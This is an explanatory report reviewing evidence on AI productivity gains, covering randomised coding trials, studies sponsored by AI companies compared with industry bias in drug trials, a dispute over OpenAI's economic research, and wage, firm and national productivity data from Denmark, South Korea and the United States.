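Still, the counts are a reason not to assume that a gain on a benchmark, or on one well-chosen task, will show up in everyday work. Hua also studied programmers who switched to a new Claude model at one of six other releases in 2026. In the week after, they merged 2.4% more pull requests than programmers who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If each new model had immediately made its users 1.8 times as productive, and they had used the time saved to do more of the same work, the increase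 would have been far above that range.

### When few people will work without AI

METR will probably find it even harder to recruit people to work without AI as the tools improve. Other researchers worry that trial results are hard to interpret because models, skills and baselines keep changing, according to *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, which is based on interviews with 16 people who run experiments on how much AI helps.

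Paying participants more would help with recruitment, but it would not restore the old comparison, because people who normally work with AI may get worse at working without it. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. *Cyborg evals* gives the example of a task that people could do without AI in eight hours in 2024 but that now takes them 20. If AI lets them finish it in five hours, a trial today would find a fourfold speed gain, even though they are only 1.6 times as fast as in 2024. Lost practice makes AI look more useful than it is, while withheld tasks make it look less useful. Nobody knows which error is larger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

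Both comparisons can be useful. An employer deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions needs to know how productive its staff would be without AI now. Someone asking how much richer AI has made the world needs to know how productive the same people would have been if AI had never existed.

METR is considering several new designs, and each has a drawback. More people should agree to work without AI if the experiments are short and well paid, but short experiments can't cover projects that last for weeks. Setting everyone the same task would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the work would again be artificial, as in laboratory studies. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. People would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

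Studies could also estimate the control group's results instead of measuring them. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes choosing tasks with a known or estimated completion time without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing people who do them with the latest coding agent. Fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model.

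This proposal, under which researchers would measure people's time with AI and estimate only their time without it, may be more reliable than it sounds. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with simple tasks, people predicted their unaided times quite accurately but misjudged their times with AI. But those tasks took about a minute and a half. An estimate that a task would take 80 hours without AI could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make the estimated speed gain wrong by the same factor.

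*Cyborg evals* favours comparing people using current models with people using the next ones, as METR did in November. This is a good way to find out whether a new model is worth switching to. Trials with a control group that works without AI are still practical for short tasks, or in jobs where few people depend on AI yet. Cruces and colleagues only needed people willing to do one task without AI for a gift card, not volunteers willing to give it up for half their working week.

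The evidence on heavy users is much weaker. The biggest claims about productivity come from people who use agents all day, including the staff of AI companies, and they are the least likely to join a trial that might randomly assign them to work without agents. A trial without them cannot confirm or rule out a tenfold gain among them.

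## Do studies by AI companies report larger gains?

Trials run outside AI companies have mostly not included people who use coding agents all day. AI companies can observe these people through their products, but they also profit when the measured gains are large. Some of the highest published figures come from studies with links to AI companies. However, university researchers have found equally large effects on similar tasks, and companies' own trials on harder work have produced much smaller ones.

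### Sponsors and drug trials

The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine, where most reports of trials name the funder. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. Their review covered 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They concluded that trials paid for by a product's manufacturer gave more favourable results and conclusions than trials with other sponsors. The conclusions of manufacturer-funded trials also agreed with the trials' results 0.83 times as often as in other trials (interval 0.70 to 0.98).

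Trials seem less likely to favour the sponsor's product when industry provides only part of the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies' choice of which trials to fund may explain some of this gap, as with the cancer drugs mentioned earlier.

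Sponsors can get such results without faking data. The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* lists subtler methods from the Cochrane review, including framing the question, designing the study, analysing the data and choosing which results to report in ways that favour the sponsor. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

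Productivity researchers can choose what to count as a gain. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reported that users accepted 30% of Copilot's suggestions and described this as "real productivity gains". But a programmer can accept a suggestion and then spend longer repairing it than writing the code by hand would have taken.

Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks for risk of bias could not explain the industry effect. These checks cover things like randomisation and missing data, and a trial can pass them all even if its research question favours the sponsor. Maier and colleagues graded programming studies with similar checklists, so a good grade in their meta-analysis doesn't rule out a sponsor's influence.

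### From a toy server to Google's code

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested Copilot, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, on 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, and the fourth was at MIT. The freelancers were randomly assigned to write a toy web server with or without Copilot. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a saving of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

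Much of the study's design favours a large measured gain. The task was short and self-contained, and writing a simple web server is a common exercise, so Copilot's training data probably contained many similar programs. The work counted as finished when the code passed twelve automatic tests, and nobody judged its quality. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The job advertisement also named Copilot and called it a productivity tool, so people in the control group knew which tool they had not been given.

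Other details of the study probably lowered the estimated gain. Five people in the Copilot group started without Copilot because they had not finished signing up. More people dropped out of the control group, and if they were slower than those who stayed, the control group's average time of 161 minutes is too low.

The participants who used Copilot guessed, on average, that it raised productivity by 35%, less than the measured gain. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average guess, so using the tool seems to have taught people little about its effect.

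In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google researchers Paradis, Grey and colleagues describe a trial with 96 of the company's engineers in the summer of 2024. The researchers adapted the web server task to be more like real work, asking the engineers to add a logging service to unfamiliar code spanning ten files. Half of the engineers could use three of Google's internal AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from instructions.

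Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a saving of 16%. Paradis and colleagues prefer an estimate of 21%, from a model that uses the logarithm of time and adjusts for differences such as seniority. The interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The paper's abstract describes the effect of AI as significant and warns that the interval is large, but doesn't mention that the 21% is not statistically significant. This is a mild case of the mismatch between conclusions and results that the Cochrane review found in drug trials.

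All the authors worked for Google, and they acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own team's tools. They say they could not test programmers outside Google because the tools were not available there, and that intellectual property constraints made it difficult to hand the work to an outside firm. Their estimate is still less than half of the one for Copilot. They think this is mainly because Google's engineers differed from the freelancers in the Copilot experiment, about half of whom earned less than $10,000 a year. Companies with a stake in the result ran both experiments, so the stake alone can't explain why one effect was so much larger.

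The Copilot figure has turned out to be unusually high. *Vibe Coding* reports that the consulting firm McKinsey found similar savings in an experiment on more than forty of its own developers, but that every later study of a broader group of programmers has found smaller savings.

### One set of trials, several possible headlines

The largest company-linked trials measured ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and then shared the data. Two of the six authors worked for Microsoft and the others for universities.

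Across the three companies, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

The same data could have produced a different headline figure. Commits, or saved changes, rose by 14%, which could be due to chance. Programmers compiled their code 38% more often, but Cui and colleagues point out that this might reflect more trial and error. Maier and colleagues used the commits in their meta-analysis, so their average doesn't include the headline 26%. Cui and colleagues registered the study only in 2024, after the experiments had ended, so readers can't check whether pull requests were always meant to be the main outcome.

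The method of comparison matters even more. The 26% estimate relies on Copilot having been offered at random. A simpler comparison of people who had started using Copilot with people who had not gives only 6%, with a much smaller standard error of 1.7 points. The random offer is the better basis because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't, but the resulting estimate is much noisier because many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks, and the company had to send reminders.

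The 26% also applies only to people who started using Copilot because they were offered it. In all three companies, 30% to 40% of the programmers never tried it. If 60% of a firm's programmers adopt a tool that makes them 26% more productive, offering it raises the firm's code output by about 16%.

Cui and colleagues also disclose a fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Nobody had recorded who used Copilot, so the researchers had to make assumptions about this. They estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including the experiment would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The data were poor enough to justify leaving them out of the main result, but few readers would have known about the experiment if the paper hadn't mentioned it.

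The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of submitted code that reviewers approved rose by about 10% in relative terms. At Accenture, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

### Estimates without a control group

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures for many occupations at once, but neither company timed anyone working with AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) draws on 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot. A Claude model read each conversation and estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. The 80% time saving mentioned in the first section comes from these estimates, which put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI. In one extreme case, the model estimated that users finished curriculum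 development in 11 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

Anthropic checked the model's estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The model ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with their 0.50. But it tended to overestimate the times, especially for short tasks, which would make the savings look too large. Anthropic had no recorded times for work done with Claude, so it could not check its estimates of how long tasks took with Claude.

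The model's estimate is also based only on the conversation, so it can only approximate the time the user spent checking or correcting the answer afterwards. Suppose the model estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. If the task would have taken 60 minutes without AI, and the user spent another 15 minutes on corrections after the chat, the actual saving is only 45%.

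Anthropic acknowledges that its figures probably overstate the current effect. It also lists randomised trials that found smaller savings, and one that found none. Anthropic calculates that productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year if every US firm adopted such tools over ten years. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a blog post from an AI vendor, reports that Anthropic later reduced this estimate to about 1.0 point after allowing for tasks on which the model is unreliable.

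In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared language models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, who reported needing 404 minutes on average. But that comparison ignores the quality of the work and the time it takes to check it. The paper therefore also considers an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

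expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − chance of success) × time by hand

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds would be 1.39 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model, trying once would slow the expert down.

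Even the 1.12 figure is calculated for hypothetical users, and some of its assumptions understate how much the model helps. The calculation treats every losing answer as worthless, although graders most often judged GPT-5's losing answers acceptable but worse than the expert's. The review times came from people grading a task for the first time, and regular users would probably get quicker.

Other assumptions favour the model. The tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by serious mistakes, although graders described about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. It also relies on the experts' own reports of how long they took. If the tasks really took 300 minutes by hand instead of 404, the gain from trying the model once would fall to a factor of 1.01, which is almost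 no gain.

### Comparing like with like

None of these studies is fully independent. The papers don't discuss whether a company could have blocked publication, so the last column is partly inference.

| Study | Who paid | Who held the data | Authors with a stake | Could a company have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Not stated | GitHub and the authors | 3 of 4 | Probably |
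| Cui and colleagues | The companies ran the trials; an MIT initiative funded two authors | The companies | 2 of 6 | Yes, by keeping the data |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google | Google | All | Probably |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | All | Yes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | OpenAI | OpenAI, which published 220 tasks | All | Probably |

The least independent studies did not consistently report the largest gains. Staff at Google and OpenAI, who fail most of the tests of independence, published estimates of 21% less time and a 1.12-fold speed-up, respectively. The larger estimate of 55.8% came from a team that included one university author.

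The type of task is a better guide to the size of the effect than company involvement. On Hedges' g, the measure Maier and colleagues used in their meta-analysis, the p-value in the Copilot experiment implies an effect of about 0.8. Their average for all seven laboratory experiments, including this one, was 0.73. The two experiments that raised the overall average most came from university teams, not GitHub. Outside programming, Cruces and colleagues, who had no company funding, found effects at least as large on a short business problem. Test scores and completion times measure different things, but these results don't suggest that a study needs a company stake to find a large effect on a short task.

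Maier and colleagues tested whether six features of the studies explained their results, but funding was not one of them. Its effect would have been hard to isolate because it overlapped with where the studies took place. All three studies in their enterprise group used data from inside companies, and two had authors who worked for companies that sell AI. The open-source studies could use public code, and most of the laboratory experiments came from universities. A comparison by funder would therefore largely compare workplaces with laboratories, and it would make company research seem less prone to exaggeration because the average effect was much smaller in enterprises.

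Studies of real work provide a fairer test, and in these the company results look more optimistic. Copilot raised output in the company trials, while METR's first trial found a slowdown. But the programmers, tools and measures all differed, and METR's participants were experts on the code they were changing. Economists from outside the AI companies found a 15% gain among call-centre staff, well within the interval for the Copilot trials. Differences in study design probably explain most of the gap between company studies and others. But the intervals are so wide that there could still be a sponsorship effect like the one in medicine.

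### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Readers can correct for a biased design if the paper describes it. For example, they can replace the 404 minutes in OpenAI's calculation with a lower figure, or add the abandoned Accenture experiment back into the average. But they can't correct for a study that a company never released, and often they don't know that it exists.

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four sources close to the situation, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes the allegation that the company had grown "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing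 Company of Silencing Research* says his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025). Both accounts can be true, since a team can take on more subjects while its managers become more careful about one of them. Cunningham's message deserves some weight because he wrote it for colleagues who knew how the team worked. But none of the reports identifies a finding that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders can't judge how much is missing or how it would change the overall evidence.

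It is also unclear which way any missing research would shift estimates of productivity. A finding that AI could replace many workers is bad publicity, but it implies that the technology is highly productive. If OpenAI held back such findings, the public record might understate what AI can do. A trial in which AI made no difference to output would also be embarrassing, but the reported allegations don't include one.

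OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both overstating immediate disruption to jobs and understating the long-run impact. It estimates that 18% of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, and Morningstar describes the study as pushing back against gloomier forecasts. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), people in the most exposed jobs already use AI for three times as many relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, though this is still a fraction of what it could do in theory.

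The report shows that OpenAI doesn't forbid the subject, but it can't settle the dispute, because its conclusion is one the company could comfortably publish. OpenAI's economic research team also writes in *The "How" and "Why"*, a post about how it chooses topics, that it strongly believes "AI is transformational". Researchers who begin with that belief may look harder for large effects than for small ones, even if nobody edits their results.

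### What only companies can study

Outsiders could not do much of this research on their own. Only Anthropic can take a random sample of all conversations with Claude. No university could have run a randomized trial offering Copilot to thousands of programmers at Microsoft and Accenture without the companies' help. Even research that doesn't need private data can be too expensive for most academics. For the main results in *GDPval*, experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so every model tested required about 2,000 hours of professional time.

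Some company research is also careful by the standards of the field. Maier and colleagues rated Google's trial as having a lower risk of bias than any of the seven laboratory experiments. Companies also sometimes publish results that don't help their marketing. In OpenAI's comparison, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by its rival Anthropic. The model's work matched or beat the experts' 47.6% of the time.

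AI companies can let outside researchers choose what to study with the companies' data. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The groups worked with aggregate data through a tool that Anthropic controls, and outsiders still can't see what happens after a user closes the chat. A better way to measure productivity would be to combine the AI company's records with those of an employer that has no stake in AI, under a contract that lets the researchers publish whatever they find.

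## Do faster tasks turn into more output, profit or pay?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, with the public record of those people's work on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. AI led the programmers to write far more code but publish only somewhat more software. Researchers who studied wages and whole companies have found little effect up to the end of 2025.

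### From code to finished software

The study covers more than 100,000 programmers and three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022 and which suggests code as the programmer types. The second, which spread from early 2025, is agents that edit files and run programs while the programmer watches. The third, available since May 2025, is agents that work on a whole task unattended and submit a pull request.

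Because these tools weren't assigned at random, Demirer and colleagues matched each programmer who adopted one with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the following months. They used the earlier year because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it where outsiders couldn't see. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

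| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

In round numbers, commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with supervised agents as well, and by 180% with all three tools. Releases, the numbered versions of a program that its makers publish, rose by only 30%. (Unattended agents can't publish releases themselves.)

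The 180% adds together estimates from different groups of people, and no single group showed it. It also gives every programmer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The weighting matters because occasional programmers gained most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and 62% among the most active.

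People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, when they would have written more code anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at programmers who adopted either of two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits. Users of Docker, which packages software, settled at about 23% more commits. Timing could therefore explain part of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

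The figure for releases covers only programmers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI, about one in six of the Claude Code users. If these people were unusually active, their commits probably rose less than average too, and the drop from 180% to 30% exaggerates how much of the gain disappeared. Demirer and colleagues report the same pattern at all levels of activity, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Releases also vary in size, so a team that publishes once a month could double its number of new features without changing its number of releases.

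Microsoft sells Copilot and supplied the data, but the three economists worked at universities, and the results are hardly favourable to the company. Microsoft's supervised agent raised commits by 43% and had no detectable effect on releases. Anthropic's Claude Code raised commits by 199%, though the people who chose it may have been more skilled.

To see whether the extra software reached users, Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, and new products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

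The number of new products rose, but in the three stores with usage data, each month's new arrivals together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier months' arrivals had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Most of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could be improving.

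### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links in software production. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when to publish, and AI has sped up these steps less than writing code. In their model, the output of each step depends on the work from the previous step and the effort people put in. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they must combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. The value that best fitted the data was 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human review.

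Suppose that making a program takes one AI-assisted step, with output A, and one human step, with output H, and that the two have equal weight:

Y = (0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Without AI, A, H and Y all equal 1. If AI raises A to 2.8, as it did for commits, and H stays at 1, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.023. Total output is then 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24, a rise of 24%. If AI made the first step instant and free, the first term would be zero and output would be 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so no improvement in A can raise output by more than 26%.

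The equal weights are only illustrative. In the fitted model, incoming work has a weight of 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single step to 59%, but software passes through several steps. With those weights, a 180% rise in commits would lead to rises of only 52% in pull requests, 29% in projects and 19% in releases. The actual increases were larger in all three, probably because agents also help with some of the later steps.

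The example also assumes that people keep spending the same time on each step. If a programmer who used to split her time equally between coding and the human step moves 37% of her coding time to the human step, output rises by 52% instead of 24%. So some of the bottleneck may disappear as teams reorganise.

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to the results for autocomplete. Weak links are also just one possible explanation for commits rising more than releases. A programmer who uses AI to start ten small experiments that they never plan to publish will produce many commits and no releases, even if no bottleneck holds them up.

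Better models could also affect how much output rises. Among programmers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off during most of 2025, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out that November. Everyone in the study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so it can't show how much the agents of late 2026 have sped up the later steps. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer reports hearing that programmers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That may well be true of writing code, but it would still be a poor guide to how much software their employers get.

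### Pay and hours in Denmark

If workers produce more, their employers might pay them more or need fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, looked for such changes in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

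Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If pay rose by 8% in both groups, the estimated effect of chatbots would be zero, even if the users had always earned more. The actual estimates for pay and hours were very close to zero. With records up to June 2024, the two economists could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

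In March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard published an update under a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They extended the records to December 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workers' own accounts agreed, with 98% of users saying that chatbots had not affected their earnings, according to RFBerlin's summary of the paper.

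But pay is a poor guide to productivity. In the first version of the study, users said that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain reached their pay. If 5% did, a 2.8% gain would raise pay by 0.14%, which is far too little to detect. Even a 20% productivity gain would raise pay by only 1%, which the updated study could not rule out. The results do show that chatbot users' pay did not quickly rise in proportion to any extra work they did.

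Comparing users with non-users would also miss a gain that a company shared among all its staff. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and found no difference in how employment or total wages changed. The company financial records stopped in 2022, so they could not test whether the workplaces that encouraged chatbots sold more or made more profit.

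Chatbots changed what people worked on. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had new tasks because of them, such as checking what a chatbot had written or drawing up rules for its use. Even some teachers who had never used chatbots had extra work, largely because their students used them. A teacher who saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for AI-written homework is faster at planning but doesn't provide more education.

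Humlum and Vestergaard did find one link with earnings. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Too few users changed occupation to affect average earnings. Chatbots may have helped these users get better jobs, but ambitious people may also be more likely both to change jobs and to try new tools.

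### Saved time in South Korea

Workers can also keep the gain for themselves by working less hard. Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). People who had used AI at work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, although about half had saved almost nothing. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4%.

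Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. People who had saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, doing the same work with less effort and having more idle time.

The correlation doesn't show that AI failed to raise output. If one worker saves no time and another saves 5% of hers, but both produce 10% more, then time saved and extra output are unrelated even though both workers have become more productive. The evidence on leisure is more direct, but weaker than the conclusion suggests. Leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. If their hours at work didn't change, that is well under half of the time they saved.

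The Danish survey's result on leisure is very different, perhaps because of how the researchers asked about it. The Danes had to say directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks. The Koreans instead reported their total hours and actual working hours separately. Both surveys also depend on people's own estimates of the time AI saves, which can be badly wrong.

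When staff spend the time they save resting, they benefit, but their employer doesn't unless the rest makes them more likely to stay. Suh and Oh found that people who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even after allowing for changes in output. So a worker who says AI has been a great help and an employer who sees no change in output may both be right.

### What executives report

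*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the companies used AI, but about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their company over the previous three years.

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that published the paper, reports that 89% of the executives surveyed saw no effect on their companies' productivity and that the average gain was 0.29%. If the 89% are right, the remaining companies gained about 2.6% on average. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years.

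Executives have a reason to defend money they have already spent on AI, so a figure this low from them deserves some weight. But they may not be in a good position to know. They used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and few companies can separate its effect from everything else that changed in three years, so they could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2%.

Finance chiefs in the United States gave higher figures in another survey from the same winter. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 of them how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. The survey also asked how AI had affected revenue and employment, which gives a second estimate:

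change in revenue per worker ≈ change in revenue − change in employment

If a company says AI raised its revenue by 1% and left its headcount unchanged, its implied productivity gain is 1%. The average implied gain was 0.6%, a third of what the same executives reported directly. The median was zero by both measures, so a minority of companies accounted for the whole average.

Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later. The executives' forecasts of revenue and employment imply a gain of 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. This could reflect a delay of about a year or ordinary optimism, since the programmers in METR's first trial gave high estimates of AI's help both before and after using it. The executives' direct estimate of the gain for 2026 was 3.0%, again higher than the implied gain.

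A company can also be right that AI has made its staff more productive even if its revenue and profits don't rise. Suppose every accounting firm uses AI to do 10% more work with the same staff, and competition forces them all to cut their fees by 10%. Each firm's revenue per worker then falls by 1%. Customers gain from the lower fees, but the firms' profits don't rise.

### Optimism and layoffs

Companies can also raise profits by cutting jobs, whether or not AI has made the remaining staff more productive. Fortune (2026), citing figures from the research firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported that employers attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of all job losses. But a chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has replaced staff than that sales are weak.

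Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor. Ma reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity. When companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts because of AI.

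Some of the companies laid people off to free up money to invest in AI, so those layoffs cannot be evidence that AI had already taken over the work. Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs, although shares in a few companies, such as the payments company Block, jumped.

Ma goes further and argues that AI layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees turn against the technology and use it badly. Companies whose employees wrote more favourably about AI in reviews were more productive. But a company in trouble is likely to have low productivity, layoffs and unhappy staff at once, even for reasons unrelated to AI. The reviews are also an uneven sample, because people choose whether to write one. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) gives this warning about a separate analysis of large US companies, which found 4,278 reviews that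 discussed AI over two and a half years, or about nine per company.

Ma's finding of no link between managers' optimism and productivity is more useful for judging hype. If managers' enthusiasm reflected what they saw in their own companies, the more enthusiastic ones should have been running companies that were more productive, or at least improving faster. The result suggests that outsiders can learn little about how well AI is working at a company from what its managers say about it. It doesn't show that the tools fail, because if every company had adopted a useful tool, the optimists' companies would be no more productive than the pessimists'.

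Falling employment among young workers may not show that AI can do their jobs, because it could have other causes. In the US occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so something else was probably responsible there up to the end of 2024. Brookings, an American think tank, reviewed this research and found the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive.

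### Output per hour in the United States

US productivity growth picked up in 2024 and 2025. Some people attribute part of the increase to AI, but Baslandze and colleagues think its role is unclear.

National figures can't show how much AI has raised productivity, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without it. If output per hour grew by 2% in a year, AI could account for 0.1 percentage points of that growth or for a full point. Ma cites evidence that remote work, or job cuts in industries such as technology, explains the growth since 2021 better than AI does.

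The likely effect of early AI tools was also too small to stand out. If American workers had saved as much time by mid-2025 as the Koreans reported, 1.4% across the whole workforce, and had turned all of it into extra output, that would have added less than 0.6 percentage points a year to growth over the two and a half years since ChatGPT's launch. Ordinary changes in the economy could hide an effect of that size. Only a very large gain, such as a doubling of office workers' output within a year, could be seen in a national figure.

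### Small gains, late gains or hidden gains?

The simplest explanation for the small average gain is that most people used AI for only a small part of their work. Employees in the United States told Yotzov and colleagues that they used it for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made them 1.5 times as productive during those hours, they would do 40.9 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a gain of about 2%. So AI can speed up the right task a lot, as controlled trials often find, and still produce only a tiny gain for a company.

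Other economists expect larger gains later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Companies may first have to train staff, reorganise work and build new systems. If a company moves five of its 100 workers from serving customers to setting up AI, its output per worker might fall by 5% at first, even though the five are building something valuable. Productivity rises once the new systems work. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve. About a quarter of the new AI tasks in the Danish survey involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, as one would expect near the bottom of the curve.

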